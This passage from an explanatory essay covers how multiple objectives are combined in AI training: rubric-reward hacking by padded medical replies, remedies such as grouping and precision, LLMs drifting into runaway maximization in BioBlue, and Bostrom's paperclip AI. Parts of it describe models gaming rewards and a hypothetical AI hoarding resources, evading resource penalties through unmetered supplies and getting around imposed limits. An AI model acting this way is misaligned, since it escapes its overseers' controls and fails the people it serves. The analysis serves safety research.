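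This changes how much the model gains by improving on a single criterion. Suppose that the model meets the criteria independently of each other, each with some probability. A small increase in one of these probabilities then raises the expected reward at a rate of

(*W* / total weight) × (product of the probabilities for the other criteria in the group).

For example, suppose a group has four criteria of equal weight. The model makes the right decision about urgency 20 per cent of the time and meets each of the three easy criteria 90 per cent of the time. Under the weighted sum, improving on any of the four is worth a quarter of the group's weight. Under the grouped rule, improving on the decision is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73 of the group's weight, and improving on an easy criterion is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.16. But if the model met each of the four criteria only 20 per cent of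 the time, improving on any one of them would be worth 0.008 of the group's weight, which would give the model very little to learn from.

When the researchers repeated the editing test with the grouped rule, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points instead of raising it by 7.3. Deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, probably because many of the replies already failed the group that contained it, so the deletion couldn't reduce their score for that group.

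The table shows the results of training Qwen3-4B with different rewards. Each figure for a trained model is an average over three seeds.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter limit on replies | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
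| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, or about a third. All three grouped runs scored higher (31.9 to 38.8) than any of the three weighted-sum runs (24.3 to 28.4).

Length does not explain the decline. Halving the length limit made replies 42 per cent shorter but barely improved their appropriateness. Nor did it help to change the weights by tripling those on critical criteria, ignoring formatting and duplicates, and penalizing unnecessary tests. As with the mathematics problems, raising the weight on a criterion does little if the model rarely meets it, and the model still receives separate rewards for meeting the easy criteria.

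For the overall score, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the reply a single mark from 1 to 10. This recovered slightly more than grouping did, but it tests the aggregation rule less precisely, because a judge that gives one mark may also penalize faults that no criterion mentions.

### Adding failure clauses

The researchers' full method, ProRubric, also rewrites the criteria. A language model turns each group of criteria into a short description of what a good reply achieves. The description ends with a *failure clause*, a condition under which the group doesn't count, however good the rest of the reply is.

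For the car accident, the method turns the 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency, explaining the possible causes, describing the expected tests, and communicating clearly. The first group, for example, fails if the reply presents the situation as non-urgent. Under a weighted sum, a model can offset a deduction by adding more material, but if a reply triggers a group's failure clause, nothing else in that group can make up for it. In the editing test, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points.

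Models trained with ProRubric averaged 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. One of them answered the message about the baby in 5,277 characters and met both criteria. But the failure clauses may not have contributed much. When the researchers removed them, appropriateness averaged 34.5. That 2.3-point drop is smaller than the variation between ProRubric runs, which scored between 34.5 and 39.8.

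Requiring every criterion to be met doesn't seem essential either. A version that gave each group of criteria one of four marks, instead of all or nothing, reached 36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage. The improvement seems to come from judging related criteria together.

Putting the whole checklist into one group removes compensation between groups. This gave an appropriateness score of 36.9, but coverage was lower, at 33.5. In about two-thirds of cases, all the replies to a question received the same reward, which left GRPO nothing to learn from.

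### What remains after grouping

The reward is still a weighted sum of the groups, so the model can make up for failing one by passing others. In the car accident example, the emergency group has a weight of 59 out of 233. A reply that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups would receive 75 per cent of the maximum reward. Adding material also continues to increase the reward. ProRubric's replies averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the untrained model's average.

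None of the rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level while the model was still learning freely. The researchers also tried a penalty for moving away from the original model. At its strongest setting, the model mostly stopped changing. ProRubric scored 53.6 for appropriateness, almost the original 54.1, but only 28.4 for coverage, and the replies were nearly as short as before training. A weaker penalty was a more useful compromise, and ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. With the same weaker penalty, the weighted sum scored 27.9 for appropriateness.

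*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the remaining gap as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious replies that omit most of what the checklist asks for. But one of its comparisons suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate published replies, each chosen from six for its checklist score, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage was about level with ProRubric's. Imitation gives a model complete replies to copy, which a reward does not, and it lowered the model's score on a medical examination by 5.7 points. Still, the result shows that the small model could roughly match its coverage under ProRubric while scoring much higher for appropriateness than it did with any of the rewards. The weighted sum had led the model to a worse result than it was capable of, as in the experiment with accuracy, format and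 length.

The effect of the sum also varied by subject. On four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing tasks. The researchers do not explain the improvement. The editing test gave some reason to expect a decline in writing too, because adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, although naming an item without analysing it had no detectable effect.

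All these scores come from language models, not clinicians. On earlier HealthBench replies that physicians had graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex replies, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness under every judge, but by different amounts: 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the judge used in training. Doubao-lite even rated the version with partial credit slightly above the untrained model.

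### What the checklist leaves out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found that training on rubrics could raise the score while making the replies worse. They offer a different explanation, that checklists omit important ways a reply can be bad. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions and compared a weak training judge with a strong one, to separate the judge's errors from flaws in the checklist.

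The strong judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In the medical run with this judge, three leading language models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

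Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight was on criteria that reward a reply for containing something. Only 8.6 per cent was on criteria that reward it for avoiding something or for making claims that the judge had to verify. A designer can easily list facts and warnings to include, but cannot list every way a reply can be misleading or padded. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5 per cent, while its rate on the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

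Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. They kept the weighted sum and did not rewrite the checklists, so their results cannot separate the effect of missing criteria from the effect of adding the criteria up. The grouping experiment can, because it changed how the criteria were combined but kept their wording. Its results suggest that adding up criteria one at a time caused about a third of the medical decline, so missing criteria could account for much of the rest.

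Another experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring that the reply answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, it raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. But the new criterion had a large weight, between about a sixth and a third of the total, and it closely resembled what the physicians' criteria measure. A designer who did not know the test in advance might not have thought of it.

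*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic way to find missing criteria. One language model writes a bad reply that satisfies the whole checklist, and another revises the checklist to catch it. For instance, a reply that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia might pass the original checklist. After up to seven rounds, the revised checklists identified the better of two replies 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for checklists that a model wrote directly. They also gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The reward was always an equally weighted sum, so better criteria can help even when the rule for combining them stays the same. The experiments do not test how much the model could still gain by meeting easy criteria instead of hard ones.

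### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure padding directly. They call coverage of the checklist *recall* and add *precision*, the share of a reply's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. To decide which sentences are necessary, they give each criterion one unit of credit and divide it equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence that repeats a point therefore gets less credit, and one whose total falls below a threshold counts as unnecessary.

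The reward is the *harmonic mean* of precision and recall:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean rewards balance between recall and precision. A reply with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 has the same ordinary average, 0.5, as a reply that scores 0.5 on both. But its harmonic mean is only 0.18, while the balanced reply's is 0.5.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. The win rate is how often another language model, judging without the checklist, chose the trained model's replies over the untrained model's.

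| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate (%) | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Checklist alone | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Checklist with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Harmonic mean | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The two general criteria measured precision. They required every part of the reply to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Adding them to the sum hardly changed the outcome. They may have had too little weight in such a long list, and a yes-or-no verdict on the whole reply gives no credit for removing only some of the padding. Moving the same concerns into a separate term, with a rule that rewards balance, had a much larger effect. This suggests that missing criteria are not the whole problem.

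Ryu and colleagues also trained a model on the ordinary average of precision and recall. It reached 55.3 for precision but only 26.2 for recall, as expected when a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. The model trained on the harmonic mean did better even by the ordinary average, with 42.9 against 40.8. So the harmonic mean raised the average as well as changing the balance, perhaps because it was easier to learn from, although the gap is small and the scores come from a different judge than the one used in training.

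Recall is still a weighted sum under this method, so a concise and accurate reply can omit the decision about urgency and make up the lost points on easier checklist criteria. The win rate also depends on a judge instructed to value accuracy and conciseness, both of which precision rewards. With different instructions, however, the win rate was even higher, at 84.8 per cent.

### Leaving out criteria at random

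*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but leaves out a random part of the checklist at each training step. It grades all replies to the same question on the same shortened list, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as a standard opening summary, then earns a reward only some of the time.

Randomly leaving out criteria does not change what the reward favours on average. If each criterion has the same chance of being left out, a reply's expected lead over the others, before GRPO rescales the scores, is its usual lead multiplied by a constant. The omissions do add random variation, which is largest when a reply's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The hope is that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvement.

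Yang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 models of three sizes, using a weaker judge for training and a stronger one for evaluation on new questions. When the 8B model was trained on the full medical checklist, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2 with the full checklist and 30.1 with half of the criteria left out. In science, the averages were 50.4 with the full checklist and 57.4 with half left out. In medicine, the best score during training was almost the same either way, so the main benefit of leaving out criteria was a smaller decline afterwards, much as with bounding a reward.

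Leaving out 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave an average of 27.7, slightly worse than using them all. A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the replies did worse still, at 27.0.

Checklists often include several criteria for the same requirement, which weakens the method. If each of three near-duplicate criteria has an even chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also grouped criteria with similar wording and left out whole groups, so that the shared requirement is dropped half the time. This raised the stronger judge's average score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the subject and the size of the model.

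Most of these figures come from single training runs, and the medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. The 4B model averaged 23.2 with the full medical checklist. In the one case that Yang and colleagues repeated, which left out half of the individual criteria, the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1.

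## Agents built to balance several needs

The checklist rewards for medical replies rarely penalised excess, so adding one more correct warning almost never lowered the score. By contrast, too much food, warmth or rest does harm, as does too little. Living things keep such quantities within a narrow range, a process biologists call *homeostasis*. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) argue that safe AI systems should be able to treat goals the same way. For goals with no natural upper limit, such as money, they favour diminishing returns.

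### Set points, ceilings and diminishing returns

Homeostasis gives each need a *set point*, a target level at which the score is highest. The table compares a set point of 10 with a ceiling of 10 and with diminishing returns that never reach zero.

| Rule | Score for an amount *x* | *x* = 5 | *x* = 10 | *x* = 20 | *x* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | ln(1 + *x*) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
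| Ceiling | *x* or 10, whichever is lower | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Set point | 10 minus the distance between *x* and 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | −980 |

The rules differ most when resources are plentiful. Under diminishing returns, an agent with resources to spare always gains a little by producing more. Once it reaches a ceiling, it neither gains nor loses by producing more, so it has no reason to avoid producing far too much. Only a set point gives it a reason to stop, because going past the set point lowers its score.

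But a set point doesn't guarantee balance when resources are scarce. Suppose two needs each have a set point of 10 and the agent has only 10 units to divide between them. With the formula in the table, an even split scores 5 + 5 and giving everything to one need scores 10 + 0. These tie because each unit below the set point adds the same amount, as in a weighted sum. If the score instead falls with the square of the distance from the set point, the even split scores −50 and giving everything to one need scores −100. The agent then splits the units evenly, because each unit raises the score most when it goes to the need furthest from its set point.

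### Low-impact agents and soft maximin

Researchers have also used several objectives to build *low-impact agents*, which should complete a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. The simplest design uses a weighted sum, subtracting a fixed penalty for each disturbance from the task reward. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse a similar design, in which an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Fixed weights give each action a score, and the probability that the agent completes the task depends on the difference between the scores.

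For example, suppose following the rule scores 10 and the probability of choosing the task is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the task's score minus the rule's. If the task scores 5, the agent breaks the rule less than 1 per cent of the time. If the task scores 15, it breaks the rule more than 99 per cent of the time. Brennan and colleagues show that this happens with any positive weight on the task, even where people never reward breaking the rule. The designer can prevent it by giving the task a weight of zero, but then the agent also gives up tasks that people usually want done.

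They compare this agent with one that learns from experience how often people reward each action in each situation. With enough experience, its choices come to match the trade-offs that people reward. Later training that rewards only the task can undo what it learned, although this takes longer if the agent has more experience and remembers all of it. A built-in prohibition would survive such training, which is a drawback if the prohibition turns out to be a mistake.

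*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) follows the computer scientist Peter Vamplew and his colleagues in arguing that agents with several objectives suit problems with safety, ethical or legal limits. The designer can keep the objectives separate and compare actions with a nonlinear rule. One such rule gives safety priority until the agent meets a set threshold, after which only the task counts. This stops a large task reward from outweighing a serious violation. But if the threshold allows two broken bottles, the agent has no reason to break fewer than two.

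Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) try to avoid such sharp boundaries in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. *Maximin* means maximizing the minimum, and a soft version puts most of the weight on the worst term without ignoring the others. They prefer a rule called SFELLA ("split-function exp-log loss aversion"). Loss aversion means treating a loss as more important than a gain of the same size.

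A simple function with this shape counts a gain of *x* as ln(1 + *x*) and a loss of *x* as 1 − *e*^*x*. Small gains and losses count almost equally. But offsetting a loss of 1 on one objective requires a gain of 4.6 on another, a loss of 2 requires a gain of nearly 600, and a loss of 3 requires a gain of about 194 million. Large losses can still be offset in principle, but in practice the agent would have to avoid them.

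The experiments used small simulated worlds. An earlier version of the work, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2022), found that SFELLA learned faster than the leading existing method. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas also compared SFELLA with another loss-averse rule, MORE, in a world where the agent gathers resources. When they added a new resource that did not run out, the SFELLA agent collected more of it and gave up very little of the old one. They conclude that SFELLA avoids some problems of threshold rules and responds more to rewards than MORE does, while remaining cautious about losses. These agents learned by following a programmed rule, whereas a language model has no such rule and has to balance its objectives by reading about them.

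### Language models that stop balancing

*BioBlue* tests whether language models can do this over long runs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each for 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the current levels, its latest rewards and the full history of the run, and output one or two whole numbers.

In the homeostasis test, the model manages two independent needs, each with a target level of 100. It chooses how much to add to each one, and the levels also rise or fall at random. Every unit it adds earns 1 point. A level within 10 of its target incurs no penalty, but outside that range the penalty at each step is ten times the distance from the target. The model receives the points and penalties for each need separately and never receives a total.

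Both models sometimes raised one need far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for 41 steps, then began adding to the second need at almost every step. By the end, the first need was 5 above its target and the second was 227 above. In another run, it added 15 units to the second need at step 31, then 20, 25 and 30. With a few interruptions, the additions grew to 325 units at step 99, when the level was 10,984 above its target. Under the formulas, that step earned 325 points for the units added and a penalty of about 110,000.

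Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one need to manage, so they could follow the idea of a set point. They could also add nothing when the level was already too high.

Another test concerns diminishing returns. The model can divide up to 10 units per step between two totals, which start at 110 and 120. The reward for each total is the increase in its logarithm, and a separate penalty grows with the gap between them. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all 10 into the first total. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154.

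This was a poor result by the benchmark's formulas. The logarithmic rewards add up to about 254 over the run, while ending with 615 units of each good would have earned about 337. At the end, one more unit of the second good would have been worth seven times as much as one of the first. The last step earned less than 1 point for the 10 units added and incurred a penalty of 460 for the imbalance.

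When Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a hint to the instructions that balance was necessary, performance improved, but some runs still failed. In one of them, GPT-4o mini balanced the two totals at first, putting 5 units into each, but five steps later it was putting all 10 into the second, and it was still doing so at step 100.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how many runs drifted. They say that the models succeeded to the end in some runs and behaved sensibly for tens of steps in many others. In an online post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that a model usually doesn't recover once it has switched to a single objective. They prefer the logs of individual runs to averages, partly because failures start at different steps and can favour either objective. Those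 are good reasons not to average the totals, but without a count of failed runs, the experiments show only that such drift can happen in simple settings, not how common it is.

### Why the models might drift

*BioBlue* offers several hypotheses but does not test them. One is that training combines rewards linearly, which would teach models that neglecting an objective is acceptable. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that a 2022 method for training a model to be helpful and harmless used linear weights, and they suggest using concave rewards instead.

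This cannot be the whole explanation. The rewards in the test of diminishing returns were already logarithmic, so a model that simply added them up would have balanced the two totals. In the homeostasis test, adding up the rewards would have shown that the penalty was far larger than the gain. If linear rewards are to blame, they must have left the models with a habit that overrides the rewards in the tests.

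Another hypothesis is that models fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain, because reinforcement learning usually rewards it. That fits the runs that ended far above the target, but it doesn't explain why the same models were good at stopping when they had only one need.

*Self-imitation* seems to fit the logs best. Under this hypothesis, a model continues the pattern of its recent answers instead of working out what the situation requires. Simple maximizing would not explain why the model adds exactly 5 more units each time, but 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy sequence to continue.

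Claude 3.5 Haiku's behavior is a milder example. In one run with the hint, it alternated between splitting the units evenly and adding 6 to the first total and 4 to the second. This made sense while the first total was lower. The totals became equal at around step 12, but the model kept alternating, and they ended at 659 and 571.

Self-imitation can also lead a model to consume too little. In a test about managing a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini settled into harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in turn, an average of 3 per step. By the end of the run the stock was full, and the regrowth formula would have allowed a harvest of 5 units at every step without reducing the stock.

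If self-imitation is the cause, removing the history of past answers should help, and the tasks are simple enough for a model to do well without that history. A later abstract of *BioBlue* also favours this explanation, but says it is still unclear why the failures happen only with multiple objectives.

Another hypothesis is that long, repetitive tasks gradually change a model's internal state. A full context window (the limit on how much text a model can take in at once) is a less likely cause, because the failures began long before the history filled it. Pihlakas and colleagues point to a similar finding from *Vending-Bench*, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, with no clear link to when its context window filled. These failures included misread delivery schedules and forgotten orders, so they don't show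 that models tend to maximize one objective.

Work on newer models is only indirectly relevant. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) find that open-ended discussions between language models tend to settle into stable patterns of behaviour that do not depend on the topic. This makes drift in long interactions more plausible, but it does not show that 2026 models would fail to balance two needs. Models have improved a great deal at long tasks since 2024, so the *BioBlue* results may be out of date.

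### Averages that look balanced

An optimizer that uses averages can miss imbalance, just as a researcher can. Suppose a coin flip gives either 10 units of one good and none of another, or the reverse. The average is a balanced 5 units of each, but no single flip gives both goods. The alternative is a guaranteed 4 units of each. The table shows how the options score when the aggregation rule is the minimum.

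| Option | Minimum of each outcome, then the average | Minimum of the average amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 0 | 5 |
| Certain (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

If the agent applies the rule to each outcome, it chooses the guaranteed 4 units of each good. If it applies the rule to the averages, it flips the coin, even though one good will certainly end up at zero. Other concave rules have the same problem, because a concave function of an average is never lower than the average of the function.

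*Risk Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) uses the standard term *expected scalarised returns* for applying the rule to each outcome before averaging. With a weighted sum, applying the rule before or after averaging gives the same result. If both weights are 1, the coin flip scores 10 and the certain option scores 8 either way.

These are the same three outcomes that showed earlier why a weighted sum can never favour a balanced point that lies in a dent in the Pareto frontier. Using the minimum instead solves that problem only if the agent applies it to each outcome. If the agent applies it to each good's average, it can score higher than the balanced point by choosing at random between two corner solutions.

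The same issue arises for agents that do not maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for acceptable levels of several criteria on average. If the acceptable level were 5 units of each good, the coin flip would meet it exactly.

Sometimes the average is what matters. If one person receives the results of 100 flips and can save both goods, they will probably end up with roughly 500 units of each. An agent that applied the minimum to each flip separately would score every flip at zero and miss this balance, so it should apply the minimum to the final totals. But if a single flip decides the future of a whole society, no later flips can supply the missing good.

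Having many copies of an agent helps only if their outcomes differ. In the model that Brennan and colleagues use, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent. Copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce, and the rest leave no descendants. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if every copy does so, they all die out the first time the environment rewards good conduct.

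If a share *f* of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth depends on

0.8 ln(*f*) + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* is 0.8. The average copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, but the population survives both kinds of generation. The logarithm appears because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one generation at zero wipes out all earlier gains. Brennan and colleagues note that the best split can change if copies face different conditions or if choosing the wrong action is not fatal.

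### Faulty sensors and changes of units

A rule that rewards balance directs effort to whichever need seems least satisfied. This protects neglected needs when the measurements are accurate, but it also lets one faulty sensor dominate the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent has 12 units of effort to divide among three equally important needs, and each unit raises a need by 1. The table shows what happens when the sensor for the third need is wrong. The set-point rule has a target of 4 for each need and penalizes the squared distance from that target.

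| Sensor for the third need | Minimum | Sum of logarithms | Set point of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Shows a quarter of the true level | 2, 2, 8 | 4, 4, 4 | 3.3, 3.3, 5.3 |
| Shows 2 less than the true level | 3.3, 3.3, 5.3 | 3.3, 3.3, 5.3 | 3.3, 3.3, 5.3 |

If an agent maximizes the minimum reading, a need whose sensor shows a quarter of the true level gets two-thirds of the effort. Maximizing the sum of logarithms avoids this error, because dividing a reading by 4 only subtracts a constant from its logarithm. However, a sensor that shows 2 less than the true level can still skew how the agent divides its effort.

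The set-point rule works fairly well here only because effort is scarce. With unlimited effort, the agent would raise the third need until the sensor read 4, when the true level would be 16. Excess is harmful for this kind of need, so the agent would do damage even though every reading was at its target.

A sensor stuck at a low number causes different problems depending on how the agent works. An agent that always attends to the lowest reading would spend all its effort on the need with the broken sensor. An agent that plans ahead would notice that nothing it does changes that reading. If it maximizes the sum of logarithms, it would stop serving that need and divide its effort between the other two. If it maximizes the minimum, it would have no reason to serve that need or to raise the other readings above the stuck one, since neither would improve its score.

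Even with accurate sensors, the minimum can be misleading if the units are badly chosen. If someone gets 7 hours of sleep and 3 meals a day, food has the lowest number. If the designer instead counts portions, with three to a meal, food rises to 9 and sleep becomes the lowest, although the person's life hasn't changed.

Soft versions of the minimum can be just as sensitive to the choice of units. With the exponential and logarithmic function described earlier, offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 194 million. If the designer measures both objectives in units twice as large, the same loss counts as 1.5, and a gain of 63 in the old units is enough to offset it. The choice of units therefore determines whether the rule almost forbids such a loss or treats it as a fairly ordinary trade-off.

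A designer can reduce this problem by dividing each need's distance from its set point by the largest distance acceptable for that need. A value of 1 then means the edge of the acceptable range for every need, whether the sensor records degrees or hours. But somebody still has to choose how wide each range is, and those widths affect how much each need counts relative to the others, much as the weights do in a weighted sum.

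## An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips

A ceiling removes an AI's reason to exceed a target, and a set point also gives it a reason not to, but neither helps much if the AI can't be sure it has reached the target. Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over all the resources it can reach. He argues that it might do the same if told to make exactly one million.

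John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes Nick Bostrom's reason why the AI might not stop at one million paperclips. A sensible AI would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, because it has only its sensors and memory to go on. A camera may have counted one paperclip twice, or the AI may falsely remember making some of them.

Suppose the score is 1 if the million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. The score can't rise above 1, but the AI ranks its plans by expected score, which is

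(probability of success × 1) + (probability of failure × 0).

The AI's expected score is the probability that it has made exactly one million paperclips. An AI that has finished the job and is 99.9 per cent sure of it has an expected score of 0.999. If more work would raise that to 0.9999, the AI gains 0.0009. A person would ignore such a small gain because they have other things to do. This AI has no other goal, so any spare resource that raises the probability is worth using.

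A recount lets the AI find and correct a shortfall. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some paperclips are missing, and a recount detects nine out of ten shortfalls, recounting and replacing the missing ones cuts the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000. Another recount with the same camera may repeat the same mistake, so the AI has a reason to build different sensors. If the paperclips must continue to exist, it also has a reason to guard them against anyone who might throw them away. Bostrom imagines the AI building a huge computer to help it think of obscure ways it may have failed. He calls this kind of outcome *infrastructure profusion*.

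The wording of the goal affects how the AI uses its spare resources. If it needs at least a million paperclips, it can make extra ones to be more certain of reaching the goal, as it does in Bostrom's version. If it needs exactly a million, extra ones would make it miss the goal, so it uses the resources to count and guard the paperclips it has.

A deadline helps more. If the goal is to have a million paperclips at noon, nothing the AI learns after noon can change its score, so it has no reason to keep recounting. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, also suggests that short time horizons make large investments in infrastructure less worthwhile. But the AI could still do a great deal before noon, and people rarely want knowledge or friendship only until a certain date.

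Danaher writes that he doesn't know what to make of Bostrom's argument, because it involves so many far-fetched possibilities. But how unlikely a possibility is matters less than whether the AI can do anything about it. If nothing else affects the score, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a miscount gives the AI a reason to act, because it can reduce that chance, whereas it has no reason to act on a doubt that no action could reduce, such as the possibility that the whole world is an illusion.

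### When every good has a ceiling

A longer list of goods has the same problem. In the three-goods example, an optimizer with a budget of 1,000 reached the ceiling of 10 units per good after spending 150, and it had no use for the other 850. That example assumed the optimizer was certain of the amounts. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the full score is 60. Suppose instead that the optimizer is only 99.9 per cent sure of each good, and that none of a good exists if it is wrong about that good. Its expected score is then 59.94, so it has a reason to spend the other 850 on recovering the missing 0.06.

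Half of the missing amount comes from friendship, which has the heaviest weight, so the optimizer gains most by checking on friendships. It might record every conversation to make sure the friendships are real. Each good the designer adds gives the optimizer something else to check.

Producing more of a good that is still below its ceiling usually adds far more to the score than checking does. Once every good reaches its ceiling, production no longer competes with checking for resources, and this is also when a powerful AI has the most resources to spare. The competition would continue if the list included a goal without a ceiling.

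### Charging for resources

Bostrom allows that the AI might stop if its goal also penalized strategies with very wide effects on the world. A simple version charges the AI for resources. Let *R* be the amount it spends on making sure, and let each unit cost one billionth of a point:

expected score = 1 − (doubt remaining after *R* units) − 0.000000001 × *R*.

The AI stops when one more unit would reduce its doubt by less than a billionth. If doubt falls as *e*^(−*R*), it stops at about 21 units, where *e*^(−*R*) is a billionth. If doubt falls as 1/*R*, it stops at about 31,600 units, where 1/*R*² is a billionth. The table also covers a slower decline and a charge a thousand times as high.

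| How doubt falls | Remaining doubt | Stops at (charge of a billionth) | Stops at (charge of a millionth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit removes the same share of the doubt | *e*^(−*R*) | 21 | 14 |
| Doubling *R* halves the doubt | 1/*R* | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| Squaring *R* halves the doubt | 1/ln *R* | 4.3 million | 11,400 |

The penalty on resource use always stops the AI eventually, but how much the AI uses before stopping depends heavily on how quickly its doubt shrinks. Doubt falls exponentially if the checks are independent and each catches the same share of the remaining errors. But the AI may not know how effective its checks are. Suppose doubt falls as *e*^(−*λR*), where *R* is the amount of resources used and *λ* measures the checks' effectiveness. If the AI gives each positive value of *λ* a probability density of *e*^(−*λ*), its average doubt is 1/(1 + *R*), which falls much more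 slowly because the checks might be nearly useless.

Large threats are harder to deal with than small doubts. If the penalty is a billionth of a point per unit, the AI would use up to 10 million units to remove a 1 per cent chance that people will melt the paperclips down. The designer can raise the penalty, but if making the paperclips takes 1,000 units and the penalty is more than a thousandth of a point per unit, the AI does best by making none.

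The AI can also evade the penalty. If the objective counts only the electricity that passes through one meter, the AI can score higher by using another supply or by building a second machine whose consumption isn't counted. *On Regularised Utility Functions* (2019) raises the separate problem that an AI would have to redefine its penalties if it changed its basic picture of the world. The essay also suggests a penalty that rises steeply with the AI's distance from Earth. This might stop the AI from spreading through space but, as the essay acknowledges, would not stop it from killing everyone on Earth.

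A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* would instead tell the AI to make ten paperclips without disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The commenter argues that an AI unable to understand this condition couldn't understand "make 10 paperclips" either. That is a fair reply to the idea that an AI would misunderstand every instruction, but making paperclips disturbs the world a little, so somebody has to decide how much disturbance is too much. The condition also gives the AI one more thing it can't be certain it has done, and it might watch people closely to check that they were carrying on as usual.

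Developers can also limit an AI's resources directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses systems that carry out only well-defined tasks with a fixed set of resources. It argues that this loses little value, because most tasks people want help with require expertise more than broad autonomy. Such a limit works as long as the AI can't get around it, but the AI still has an incentive to try, because its score rises whenever it becomes more certain that it has made exactly one million paperclips.

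### Accepting anything good enough

A ceiling limits only the score, so the AI still searches for the plan with the highest expected score, however extreme that plan is. The designer could limit the search instead. One way is *satisficing*, a term associated with the economist Herbert Simon for accepting any option that is good enough.

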